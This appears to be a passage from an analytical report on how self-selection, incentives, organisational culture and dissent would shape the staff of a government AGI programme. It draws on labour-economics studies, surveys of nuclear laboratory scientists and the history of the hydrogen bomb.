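People who are dismissed can lose a mission they value as well as a salary. If Martin valued the mission at $1.9 million a year, the government post would be worth $2.1 million to him, so dismissal would leave him $100,000 a year worse off even if he found a $2 million job at once. At the same 40% risk of dismissal, refusing would cost him $40,000 on average, and if he disliked the request only as much as Nora and Oscar do, he would sign too. But if he came to make AI safer, an order to hide a dangerous result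 would remove much of his reason for staying, so he would have less to lose by refusing, while Oscar's salary would be worth as much to him as before. A hawk who thought the programme was still on course to beat its rival might also see no reason to risk his job.

Outside options can change after someone joins, too. Two years of unclassified work at an agency might help a young engineer get a better job, but ten years of secret research could make it harder to find one, since the researcher could not publish the work or describe it in detail at an interview. Someone who joined with plenty of other offers might then become as dependent on the programme as Oscar.

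The Mexican and Zambian experiments did not test whether staff with poor alternatives were more obedient, so the argument that they would be rests on reasoning about incentives. Obedience would have some benefits. Oscar might be more careful than Nora about leaving his phone outside a secure room, for example. He could also overestimate the risk of refusing, because if the programme badly needed staff, his manager might complain and then do nothing.

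### When the government has the best job

Some able people would join for things that no company could give them. When Aiken and colleagues asked AI professionals about the benefits of defence work, the most popular were interesting problems and unusual resources. A government could offer classified intelligence about a rival's AI systems, for example, which would interest a hawk and perhaps an idealist who wanted to know how dangerous those systems were. Codebreaking agencies have a similar advantage in hiring mathematicians, because they can offer problems that few other employers may lawfully work on.

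Computing power is a less certain draw. Company researchers already have very large computers, so a government machine would appeal to them only if it were bigger or they could get more time on it. University scientists usually have far less computing power, so it might attract more of them, but the programme's ban on publishing could put some of them off.

The chance to work on AGI attracts people to a government project only if they cannot do that work elsewhere. Suppose Martin values working on AGI at $400,000 a year. While companies are also trying to build it, he can do that work in either place, so it gives him no reason to choose the government. Now suppose the government forbids anyone outside its programme to train the largest models, and the best private job left to Martin pays $500,000. The government job pays $200,000, and he values its mission at $150,000. Adding the $400,000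 he places on working on AGI makes the job worth $750,000 to him, so he joins even though the government has not raised the salary.

Current US policy is to buy AI from several competing companies, so Martin still has his $2 million offer. If the government instead paid a contractor to build AGI, the contractor could match that offer, and the flat pay scale would matter much less. A government monopoly would bring in more of the most capable researchers, but they would have nowhere else to do the work they cared about most. Martin would then risk losing $250,000 a year if he refused an order, which is more than Oscar would risk.

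## Whether the recruits would take more risk

Someone who cannot afford to lose her job may be very careful about her own career and still approve a dangerous experiment. A workforce that valued job security would therefore not necessarily run a cautious programme.

How much risk the staff took would depend on how likely they thought a disaster was and how high a chance of one they would accept. Recruits might differ from other researchers on both, with one difference leading them to take more risk and the other less. Suppose Paula would accept a 4% chance of disaster but thinks the chance is 10%, while Quentin would accept only a 2% chance but thinks it is 1%. Quentin would go ahead and Paula would not, even though he tolerates less risk.

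### Public employees and personal risk

Most studies have found that government employees take fewer risks with their own money and careers than company employees do. Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2012), in *Public Sector Employees*, used a Dutch survey from 2000 that let each respondent choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity, each worth about €11. Among 2,662 employees, 48% of those in the private sector chose the lottery ticket, compared with 35% of those in the public sector. Adjusting for sex, education, income and other characteristics reduced the gap to about seven percentage points.

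In *Risk Aversion and Sorting into Public Sector Employment*, Pfeifer (2011) found in two German datasets that more risk-averse people tended to take government jobs. People's attitudes to career risk and unemployment mattered more than their attitude to risk in general, which suggests that job security was the main attraction. Pfeifer also found that people willing to take risks earned more in the private sector but not in the public sector.

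The difference seems to exist before people start work. *Risk aversion and public sector employment* (Chang) followed the savings and property of 6,276 South Korean employees from 2000 to 2017. Public employees already held safer assets when they first entered the sector, and the gap stayed about the same over their careers. *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization* (Lee, Wang and Tai, 2026) found that working for the government hardly changed people's attitudes to risk in Germany. Self-selection therefore probably explains most of the difference.

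But Chang cites an experiment in which public managers were no more risk-averse than private ones, and were less so in some conditions. The public-sector workers in Buurman and colleagues' Dutch study included teachers, nurses and welfare workers, who may have little in common with scientists in a secret laboratory.

### Sorting into a risky job

*Compensating Differentials in Experimental Labor Markets* tested directly whether people choose jobs by their attitude to risk. Carpenter, Matthews and Robbett (2015) put 90 American students into labour markets, each with two managers and four workers. The workers added up numbers for a minute at a time, and each manager set the pay per correct answer. One manager's firm always paid what it owed, while at the other a worker had a one in four chance of losing the whole period's pay.

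The risky firm had to offer more. When workers had to pay a high cost to switch firms, its rate of pay was about 20% higher than the safe firm's. When switching was cheap, the gap was about five percentage points smaller, because workers who minded the risk less could move to the risky firm. (Even the larger premium did not make up for the danger. A worker would have needed a third more pay just to earn the same on average.)

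Before the work began, Carpenter and colleagues asked the students to choose between lotteries. Their choices when the odds were known did not predict who would work at the risky firm. When switching was cheap, the students who avoided the risky firm were those who disliked unknown odds, and those who took bigger gambles when the researchers described the same lotteries in terms of losses. The Dutch lottery ticket may therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond to a programme whose chances of success nobody could calculate.

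Staff at a company under state direction would be more like the students who faced a high switching cost, so this kind of sorting would be weaker there than in a new government laboratory.

A state AGI programme might not attract people who want security. Federal jobs may not look secure after the recent cuts to the US government's technology staff, and a new president could cancel a secret programme. A researcher who left a well-paid company job to join would be taking a considerable career risk. If the jobs looked insecure, the usual pattern could disappear or reverse, and the most cautious researchers would stay in their current jobs.

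### A danger that falls on everyone

Someone can avoid the dangers of an oil rig by turning down a job there, but a researcher who turns down a job at an AGI programme would face almost the same danger from a worldwide disaster it caused as if she had joined, unless her own work would have made the disaster more or less likely. Fear for her own life therefore gives her little reason to stay away, and the sorting in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment would not apply to this danger. It could still apply to dangers that come with the job, such as losing a clearance or being unable to find other work.

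Tolerance for a catastrophe also depends on different things from tolerance for a financial loss. Compared with stopping, let going ahead be worth *G* if nothing goes wrong and cost *L* if there is a disaster. If *p* is the chance of disaster, someone who weighs the average outcome goes ahead when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*,

which is the same as

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the limit on acceptable danger, *t*, from the model of risk tolerance at the start. Anna, who would stop a training run at a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, must think a disaster would be 99 times as bad as success would be good. Ben would accept up to a 1 in 5 chance, so his ratio is four to one. That would make sense if he thought losing to a rival was about as bad as the disaster and stopping would raise the chance of losing by 25 percentage points.

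Neither calculation depends on how much risk Anna or Ben takes in private life. A security hawk could keep all his savings in government bonds and still accept a high chance of catastrophe because he thinks the alternative is worse. A researcher who gambles at weekends might refuse to impose a 1 in 1,000 risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

Personal caution could even make staff less willing to prevent a disaster. Suppose Rosa must decide whether to delay a training run for a month. Her manager may blame her for the lost time if she delays it and finds nothing. If she approves it and a worldwide disaster follows, she will probably suffer no more than anyone else. If she thinks mainly of her own position, she will be most careful about accidents that an inquiry could trace to her, such as a damaged machine or a leaked file. Chang also cites evidence that risk aversion weakens the link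 between identifying with an organisation and being willing to blow the whistle.

A person's concern for others affects how large *L* is to them, and Buurman and colleagues measured something close to that concern. They found that 24% of public employees gave their reward to charity, against 22% of private employees. New public employees were significantly more likely to give than new private ones, but those with long service were less likely. The study compared different people at one point in time, so the long-serving employees may always have been less generous. Some public employees may also have felt they already gave enough at work. An €11 donation is weak evidence of how someone would weigh the safety of the whole population.

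General attitudes to risk may still carry over somewhat. If so, a stable, well-funded government laboratory might attract people who are slightly more cautious about everything. But the studies of public employees give no reason to expect a large effect, and people's beliefs about the danger could easily outweigh it.

### Why people join what they overrate

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) explains how sensible people can end up too optimistic about their own projects. People start with different beliefs about which course of action will succeed, and each chooses the one that looks best to them. Overestimating an action's chances makes it look better, so a person is more likely to choose an action whose chances she has overestimated than one whose chances she has underestimated.

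Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that a state AGI programme would end in disaster, and their answers are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The average is about 17%. If only those with estimates below 10% join, the average among the staff is 3.8%. The staff might be right. But if the true figure is close to 17%, they would, on average, have underestimated the danger by a factor of more than four.

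This sorting can produce overoptimism even if the field as a whole makes no systematic error. Suppose a state laboratory and a company laboratory each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Each researcher estimates the risk at either 5% or 15% for each laboratory, with every combination equally likely. She joins the one that looks safer, or tosses a coin if they look the same. In three cases out of four, she rates at least one laboratory at 5%, so researchers' average estimate is 7.5% for the laboratory they join and 12.5% for the other. On average, the staff at both laboratories would therefore underestimate the risk from their own and believe it was the safer one.

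If a researcher could choose among four such laboratories, the average risk estimate for the one chosen would fall to about 5.6%, because the researcher would be more likely to find at least one that looked safe.

Van den Steen shows that the same mechanism leads people to credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside events. After a narrow escape, a programme's staff might blame only a faulty instrument when they should also have raised their estimate of the danger. The mechanism also makes people think their estimates are more precise than they are. An engineer who was too sure that the risk was 3% would see little point in another month of tests.

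The effect depends on why people join. A researcher who joins for the pay or because her friends are there has not chosen the programme because it seems safe, so her estimate of the risk should be no more optimistic than the field's. Researchers could also correct for the bias. Someone who knew that equally well-informed colleagues had refused to join could treat their refusal as evidence of risk and raise her own estimate, but only if she knew their reasons, since many might have refused over secrecy or weapons.

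Safety idealists select themselves in the opposite direction, because they join when they think the danger is high. If the two most worried of the ten researchers, at 40% and 50%, joined the five least worried, the average estimate among the seven would be 15.6%, close to that of the whole field. But five of the seven would still put the risk below 10%. If everyone would accept a risk of up to 10%, the seven would vote five to two to go ahead with the programme, while a vote of all ten researchers would be tied.

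### Scientists inside and outside the nuclear laboratories

Scientists' beliefs about nuclear risk differ by employer. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those at universities or in state and local government tended to see nuclear energy and waste as more dangerous than those at federal organisations or private research laboratories, or those working as business consultants. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the type of employer made a difference independently of field.

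*Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994) reports a larger survey of groups on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. The researchers received responses from 1,226 technical staff at four US national laboratories and 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of nuclear weapons policy. They also interviewed 1,301 members of the public. Sandia, one of the laboratories, paid for the study.

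Respondents rated the risks of making, testing, moving, storing and dismantling American nuclear weapons, and of storing the radioactive material left over. They also judged how likely a weapon was to go off by accident or be used without the president's permission. When Jenkins-Smith and colleagues combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 10, laboratory staff averaged 2.9 points lower than UCS members and 3.2 points lower than the public.

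The order reversed for threats from abroad. On an index covering nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism, laboratory staff averaged 0.72 points higher than UCS members. About half of the laboratory staff thought the break-up of the Soviet Union had made the United States more likely to be involved in a nuclear war, compared with slightly less than a third of UCS members.

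The groups' scores overlapped on both measures. If each group's scores followed a bell curve with the spread implied by the published figures, a randomly chosen laboratory employee would rate the risks of managing American weapons higher than a randomly chosen UCS member about 15% of the time. On the foreign-threat index, the UCS member would score higher about 38% of the time.

Both differences would make the laboratory staff more willing to go ahead with a risky project. Someone who thinks the work is safe has a low *p*, and someone who thinks foreign threats are serious has a larger *G* because they see more to gain from the work. If the staff of a state AGI programme held similar beliefs about AI, they could take more risk than their critics would, even if both groups cared equally about preventing a disaster.

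But the survey probably exaggerates how much an employer's staff differ from other scientists. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues chose the two groups because they expected them to disagree, and people usually join the UCS because they are already worried. The sample is also an imperfect one of weapons scientists, because two of the four laboratories did not normally do weapons research, and Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, declined to take part. Just over half of the people approached in each group replied.

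The laboratory staff might also have been right, since many of them knew more about the safety devices on nuclear weapons than outsiders did. The public's higher estimates are not a reliable standard, because 78% of the public thought Germany had nuclear weapons. Among the laboratory staff, each extra point of self-rated knowledge of nuclear technology, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a risk score about 0.4 points lower. The full range of that scale would correspond to only 2.4 points, less than the gap between the laboratories and the UCS. People who rate their own knowledge highly may also just be more confident.

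### Different beliefs, similar caution

Another survey question helps separate how dangerous respondents thought radiation was from how much risk they would accept. Scientists disagreed at the time about whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer. Some thought doses below a threshold did almost no harm, some thought the harm was proportional to the dose, and some thought small doses were disproportionately harmful. Respondents said which view they thought most likely and which one regulators should assume when setting safety standards.

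*From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) analysed answers from 872 respondents from the laboratories and 865 from the UCS, all with a master's degree or doctorate.

| Answer | Laboratory scientists | UCS scientists |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless threshold is most likely | 70% | 48% |
| Regulators should assume a harmless threshold | 28% | 16% |
| Regulators should assume harm in proportion to the dose | 43% | 36% |
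| Regulators should assume small doses are disproportionately harmful | 17% | 36% |
| Wanted a stricter assumption than their own best guess (excluding "don't know") | 53% | 50% |

About half of each group wanted regulators to be more cautious than their own best guess required, and fewer than 1% wanted them to be less cautious. The laboratory scientists therefore seem to have been about as willing as the UCS scientists to allow for being wrong. The comparison slightly favours the laboratory scientists, because more UCS scientists already held the most worried view and could not choose a stricter one. The two groups still recommended different standards, largely because they started from different beliefs.

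Barke and colleagues also asked when it was acceptable to impose risks on people without their consent. Laboratory scientists were more willing to impose such risks by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. Laboratory staff and UCS members differed by about one and a half standard deviations in their beliefs about the risks of managing weapons. The questions and samples were not identical, but in this case differences in belief seem to have been much larger than differences in risk tolerance.

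An AGI programme that asked applicants how much they valued safety might therefore find little difference between its recruits and its critics. It would learn more by asking applicants how likely they thought particular failures were and what evidence would change their minds.

None of these surveys can separate selection from socialisation, because the respondents already worked for the laboratories or belonged to the UCS. Barke and colleagues suggest that people may join organisations they agree with, that their colleagues may influence them, and that an organisation's interests may affect its members' beliefs.

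### The comparison with company laboratories

If a government did not build AGI, companies probably would, so the most useful comparison is between a state programme's staff and the staff of company laboratories. Company staff have also chosen to build advanced AI, and the most worried researchers may have refused to join them. In the example of the two laboratories, the company's staff were just as overoptimistic as the state's. In Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey, scientists in federal organisations and in private research laboratories were both less worried about nuclear risks than those in universities, which is a reason to expect only a small difference between state and company staff.

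Company researchers often own shares, which can give them a financial reason to hurry. Suppose Simon owns $5 million of shares in his company, and releasing a model now instead of after six months of tests would raise their value by $1 million. The most he can lose on the shares is $5 million, whether the company goes bankrupt or the model causes a worldwide catastrophe. With a *G* of 1 and an *L* of 5, he gains financially, on average, from releasing the model now if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 6. Simon presumably cares about more than his shares, but they give him a reason to accept a much higher risk than Anna's limit of 1 in 100.

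Teresa does the same work in a government laboratory for a fixed salary, so an early release earns her nothing. But shares can also make people careful. An ordinary scandal that halved the share price would cost Simon $2.5 million, while Teresa might lose nothing from a similar scandal at her laboratory, particularly if the government kept it secret. Company staff could therefore be more careful than government staff about failures that upset customers, and less careful about failures that would be far worse for the world than for the company.

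Shares probably also affect who joins. Someone who accepts them in place of salary must be comfortable with an uncertain income and will usually expect the company to succeed. This fits Pfeifer's finding that the private sector rewards risk-taking with higher pay. A state programme with fixed salaries would attract fewer people who wanted to get rich quickly, so it might be more cautious.

The state's mission could have the opposite effect. A company researcher stands to lose money and prestige if a competitor gets ahead. A hawk in a state programme may think that losing would put his country at the mercy of an enemy, which makes *G* much larger and raises the danger he would accept. Company executives sometimes warn about foreign rivals too, but a state programme founded to beat one would probably attract more people persuaded by such warnings.

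The result would also depend on where the programme recruited. In the example of the ten researchers, suppose the five least worried already work at companies, where their average estimate of the danger is 3.8%. If the government took over the companies and everyone stayed, the average would not change. If it set up a new laboratory and attracted only the three least worried, the average would be 2%. Suppose instead that the laboratory recruited the most worried company researcher, at 8%, and two university scientists, at 12% and 20%, who would not work for a company but trusted the government to be more careful. The average would then be about 13%, which is lower than the field's average but more than three times the companies'.

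## How a mix of recruits becomes a culture

Some of the people who start a state AGI programme will leave before it finishes, managers will hire others, and those who stay will influence one another. If the first recruits are slightly less cautious than others in the field, that difference could fade or grow over the years.

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how such a difference could grow. In his account, known as the attraction-selection-attrition model, people are attracted to organisations that suit them, employers select applicants who resemble the existing staff, and people who turn out not to fit leave. Each round makes the staff more alike. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes Schneider as calling people's attributes "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

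### Ninety cautious people

Suppose a programme has 300 staff, of whom 90 are cautious. Each year 20% of the cautious staff leave, perhaps because they are tired of losing arguments, along with 10% of the others. In the first year 18 cautious people and 21 others go, leaving 39 posts to fill. If 30% of the new hires are cautious, the programme gains about 12 cautious people and ends the year with 84.

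After that, the number depends on how possible recruits react to the existing staff. Cautious researchers might apply at the same rate whatever they hear about the programme. Or they might lose interest as people like them become rarer there, while the remaining staff recommend like-minded friends.

| Share of cautious people among new recruits | Cautious staff after 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
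|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 68 | 59 | 53 |
| Halfway between 30% and their current share of the staff | 65 | 51 | 35 |
| Equal to their current share of the staff | 61 | 40 | 0 |

Even in the last row, the number of cautious people falls slowly, and about 15 would remain after twenty years. After three years, the programme would have between 72 and 74 in all three cases. If it built AGI that quickly, the choice of the first 300 people would matter far more than anything later recruits heard about them.

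The difference in leaving rates starts the decline, and the way recruits react makes it worse. Suppose instead that everyone leaves at 10% a year and the programme begins with only 60 cautious people, rather than the 90 that a random draw from the field would have given it. Half of that gap closes in about seven years if 30% of new recruits are always cautious, but it never closes if new recruits always resemble the current staff.

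Leaving rates could also differ in the other direction. If a president slowed the programme down, security hawks might be the first to resign.

The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the first step by asking participants to choose between job offers from two organisations. Those who accepted one offer differed from those who accepted the other in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs measured. A secret AGI project might divide applicants more sharply than those two employers did, but the result is a reason not to assume that every workplace attracts its own type.

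### Agreement saves time but discourages checking

Staff who think alike can be very effective. *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) showed that in organisations with shared beliefs and values, managers delegate more and monitor less, staff put in more effort, and people coordinate faster. A manager who expects an engineer to make the choice she would have made has little reason to check his work. But shared beliefs also lead people to experiment less and collect less information.

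An example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model may have a flaw that a two-week test would reveal, and that would take 50 weeks to repair later if nobody found it. The test is worth running for anyone who puts the chance of the flaw above 4%. Ursula puts it at 2%, and if her colleagues agree with her, they skip the test.

Now suppose that Victor, who puts the chance at 30%, must also approve the model and wants to spend ten weeks redesigning it. Ursula is 98% sure that the two-week test would find nothing and settle the argument, so she would rather run the test than do the redesign. Victor's disagreement gives her a reason to look for evidence she would otherwise have ignored, but it also gives her a reason to ask for a different colleague.

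Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* gives two reasons why members of an organisation come to agree. People prefer colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect such colleagues to "do the right thing", and people who work together learn from the same events. A shared culture can therefore arise as a side effect of other decisions, and it can outlast the people who began it. The paper also concludes that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in agreement among their members. Ursula would see a second Ursula as a reliable colleague, but an outsider who did not know whether Ursula or Victor was right would see that the two Ursulas were likely to make the same mistake.

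People may also act as if they agree when they do not. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse how shared beliefs create social norms and why people may enforce norms that contradict their own beliefs. An engineer who privately doubts the schedule might still criticise a colleague for holding up a training run, expecting everyone else to approve. The colleague would then mistake her for another enthusiast. Li and Van den Steen found that such norms are more likely in attractive organisations, and an AGI programme with the country's largest computers could well be one.

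### The scientists at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had once campaigned against nuclear weapons, spent more than two years living among the staff of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California towards the end of the Cold War. He described them in his book *Nuclear Rites*. Without a security clearance, he could go no further into the laboratory than the cafeteria, so he shared houses with employees, went to their churches and joined the laboratory's basketball and baseball teams.

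In his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson said he had expected to meet right-wing Republicans, but more of the weapons scientists he met were liberal than conservative. Some had protested the Vietnam War or taken part in the civil rights movement. Because he found most of his interviewees through other interviewees, he may have met too many people from the same circles. Few of the scientists had joined for political reasons. They talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, and the lasers and supercomputers. A professor who had trained some of them told Gusterson that his gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the most ruthlessly competitive ones became professors.

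In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), Gusterson described a man who had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and left university when physics jobs were scarce. He had few other options when he accepted a job in nuclear weapons, but he also had a moral argument for it. He reasoned that conventional weapons killed people but nuclear weapons saved lives by deterring war.

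Livermore's scientists differed in their politics but largely agreed about the bomb. They told Gusterson that nobody would ever use the weapons they designed and that they had no nightmares about nuclear war. Most trusted Western countries with nuclear weapons but not countries such as Iran and North Korea. An AGI programme could likewise employ as many Democrats as Republicans but almost nobody who doubted that it could control what it was building. That would fit the Sandia-funded survey, in which laboratory scientists and their critics differed mainly in how dangerous they thought the weapons were.

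Self-selection must explain some of this agreement, since people who expected a nuclear war to start by accident had good reason to work elsewhere. But Gusterson thought the laboratory also changed people. He wrote that it "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", in a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. He treated getting a security clearance as a rite of passage, according to Yee's review of *Nuclear Rites* (1998). New employees learned to call a bomb a "device". A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing for a single nuclear test, and Gusterson thought seeing the bomb behave as predicted helped convince designers that they controlled the weapons.

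Gusterson changed too. He had arrived afraid of the bomb and had bad dreams about it, but he told Dreifus that he gradually absorbed the scientists' ease and the dreams stopped. He had never applied to work at the laboratory and had no career there to protect, so neither self-selection nor fear of a manager can explain the change. The end of the Cold War might explain some of it.

The scientists' agreement also looked more complete than it was. When Gusterson asked about ethics, one person after another told him he was lucky to have found them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues did not. The laboratory gave them nowhere to discuss it together. Donald King, a laboratory administrator who resigned and joined the anti-nuclear movement, also believed that most employees had hardly considered whether their work was moral. He may have been right about many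 of them, but Gusterson's interviewees had assumed the same about one another. Someone with doubts about an AGI programme could easily conclude from colleagues' silence that nobody shared those doubts.

Few people at the laboratories also seem to have looked into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the United States and other nuclear powers had promised to negotiate an end to the arms race and eventual disarmament. Gusterson told the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in a 2008 interview that most people he met at the laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not know about this promise. One warhead designer told him flatly that he was wrong, so Gusterson posted him a copy of the treaty. The designer did not need to know about the promise to do his job, and probably had few colleagues who would have brought it up.

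### Recruiting for the hydrogen bomb

The sorting of American physicists was easier to see in 1950. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some scientists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful. A committee of government advisers opposed an all-out effort to build one. It was led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead, and Los Alamos had to find physicists to do it.

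Several of the best physicists refused to work on the weapon. Hans Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in February that developing it was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", though he might reconsider if war broke out. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'", according to a letter quoted in *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, complained that senior physicists such as Oppenheimer and Bethe lacked enthusiasm and influenced others. Julian Schwinger, a Harvard theorist, would not come either, but Bradbury thought he might if James Conant, Harvard's president and another opponent of the bomb, encouraged him. A few well-respected people could therefore affect the choices of many others.

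When Bethe visited Los Alamos around 1 April 1950 and defended the advisers' position, he met "almost universal hostility", he recalled in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (written in 1954, published in 1982). This may be partly because so many people had left. The Theoretical Division had shrunk from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946, mostly because people wanted to return to teaching and open research. Preferring open science is different from objecting to weapons, but either would have made a physicist less likely to be at Los Alamos in 1950.

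Bethe later gave a different impression in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview* (1993), where he said that most people at Los Alamos had not wanted anything to do with the original design for the hydrogen bomb. His earlier account is closer to the events, but he wrote it to answer a book that gave Los Alamos no credit for the bomb, so he had a reason to stress how keen its staff had been. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, also described the staff in early 1951 as having been "most enthusiastic".

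However enthusiastic the scientists at Los Alamos were about the hydrogen bomb, one of them still found the main flaw in its design. Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician there, decided on his own initiative to check calculations made in 1946 by the group under Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate. Ulam and a colleague found that the calculations were wrong and that the bomb would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen. Ulam later wrote that he had never had moral doubts about the project, so a programme can get honest checking without employing moral objectors. Enrico Fermi, who had called the weapon an evil thing in 1949, worked with Ulam in the summer of 1950 and found further problems.

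Other staff went on preparing at full speed to test a different part of the design, even though Ulam's results had made the whole project's success very doubtful. Bethe took this as a sign of how far they would follow Teller.

Bethe joined the H-bomb work in the summer of 1950, after the Korean War had begun. He wanted to "clinch the argument that the H-bomb would not work", as Los Alamos National Laboratory's profile quotes him. He believed that if he succeeded, neither side could build one. But early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a design that probably would work. Bethe reasoned that the Soviet Union could find it too, and that it was better for the United States to be first.

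Bethe's moral view hardly changed. In 1993 he said the bomb was "just as bad" once it was feasible, and that he would have loved it if nobody had ever built one. But he had changed his mind about what was possible and what a rival would do. In the same way, a safety idealist who joined an AGI programme hoping to show that a method was too dangerous to work could, without any pressure from colleagues, end up helping with it.

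While some opponents of the hydrogen bomb were joining, its supporters were trying to remove others from influential posts. William Borden, a congressional aide, wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to fill its vacancies with people who favoured the weapon. In the spring of 1952 several scientists urged Truman not to reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee, and Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and a third opponent, Lee DuBridge, run out. Borden suggested checking whether each possible replacement was on "Oppie's team" or the team that wanted to build hydrogen bombs.

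The most prominent person to leave Los Alamos, though, was Teller. He thought the laboratory was too slow and disliked the choice of project leader, so he left in the autumn of 1951 and campaigned for a second laboratory. The first test of the new design went ahead without him in November 1952 and succeeded. In Schneider's terms he was a misfit, but one who wanted to move faster than his colleagues.

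The government opened the second laboratory, Livermore, in July 1952. Psychologists who use Schneider's model expect founders to have a lasting influence, because founders choose the first staff, who then attract others like them. But when Gusterson studied both laboratories more than thirty years later, he found many liberals at Livermore and thought Los Alamos was more Republican. Teller may have influenced Livermore's technical ambitions, but he did not produce a staff who shared his politics.

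### Who joins the army, and what the army changes

Neither Gusterson nor the historians of the hydrogen bomb could compare scientists' opinions before and after they joined. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) made that kind of comparison for the personalities of young German men. It first tested them at school, before some did military service and others chose civilian service.

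The future soldiers were already less agreeable (less warm and considerate), less prone to worry and less open to new experiences. To find out whether service then changed them, Jackson and colleagues compared 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had had similar personalities at school. People usually become more agreeable at that age, and two years after the first test the civilians' average agreeableness had risen by 0.32 standard deviations and the soldiers' by 0.21, according to Fradera's summary, *Be all you can be* (2012). The soldiers were still less agreeable five years after their training.

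Socialisation during service therefore widened a difference that self-selection had already produced. The additional gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the men had served for only nine months, whereas a researcher might spend several years in an AGI programme.

The soldiers and civilians became more conscientious at about the same rate. This is some evidence that military service does not teach people to be careful, and it suggests that an AGI programme that wanted careful staff should not rely on military experience alone. The study is a limited guide to scientists, because it covered men who had just left school, and the matching could only account for traits the researchers had measured.

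### When people have little choice

People can self-select only when they have alternatives, so conscription should weaken self-selection because the state takes people whether or not the work suits them. *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* compares conscription to an experimental intervention for that reason, and because it affects young men at a predictable age. But even conscripts may have some choice. Germany let objectors do civilian service instead, and the men who chose this differed from those who did not.

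Moving a whole company into a state programme would also weaken sorting at first. But if 90 of its 300 researchers were cautious and began leaving at twice their colleagues' rate, the numbers in the table would apply from then on.

Suppose the government persuaded everyone to stay, perhaps with large bonuses. The programme's 90 cautious people might still become less cautious. If 6% of those who were still cautious changed their minds each year, 66 would be left after five years, about as many as if the programme had been losing cautious people through resignations instead. An inspector who looked only at staff turnover would miss this change.

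The Soviet nuclear programme shows how people can work towards a common goal with little freedom to choose it. Scientists in its closed institutes could not simply resign and work elsewhere. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, oversaw the work. While interviewing Bethe in 1993, the historian Richard Rhodes said a former guard had told him that even generals hid when Beria visited. But two or three people who had worked on the bombs told Rhodes that they had been driven less by communism than by a desperation like the one Bethe had felt about Germany during the war.

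These were a few people's memories more than forty years later, but a country that had just been invaded would not have needed to search for scientists who feared another invasion. A government that convinced its AI researchers of a similar threat might make them hawkish, even if none were hawks when they joined. If it also stopped them from leaving, it would keep the researchers it had not convinced, but managers could no longer use resignations to judge how many there were.

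## Whether dissent would survive

Dissent is disagreement expressed in a way that could change a decision. A state AGI programme would have it only if some staff disagreed with their leaders, could say so without wrecking their careers, and gave leaders a reason to listen. Self-selection might leave few critics on the staff, but a secret programme can also employ many critics and ignore them.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

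In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, so they spend longer trying to change things. Exit and voice can support each other, since managers take a complaint more seriously from someone who might resign. But where leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first. Hirschman (1994) wrote that voice was "fatally weakened" when an organisation lost its most valuable members.

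One person's departure can keep a whole group from objecting. Suppose ten engineers doubt that a training run is safe. The boldest will object alone, the next will object if one other person already has, the next if two have, and so on, so all ten end up objecting. But if the boldest resigns first, the other nine each wait for someone else to object, and the director hears no objections.

A safety idealist is the recruit most likely to speak up first, and may also be the most likely to leave. If managers ignored her for a year, she might decide she could do more elsewhere. A less employable recruit would probably keep quiet to protect his job. A security hawk would have little to object to while the programme moved fast. If a president slowed it down, the hawk might complain loudly and then leave to campaign against the delay, as Edward Teller did in 1951.

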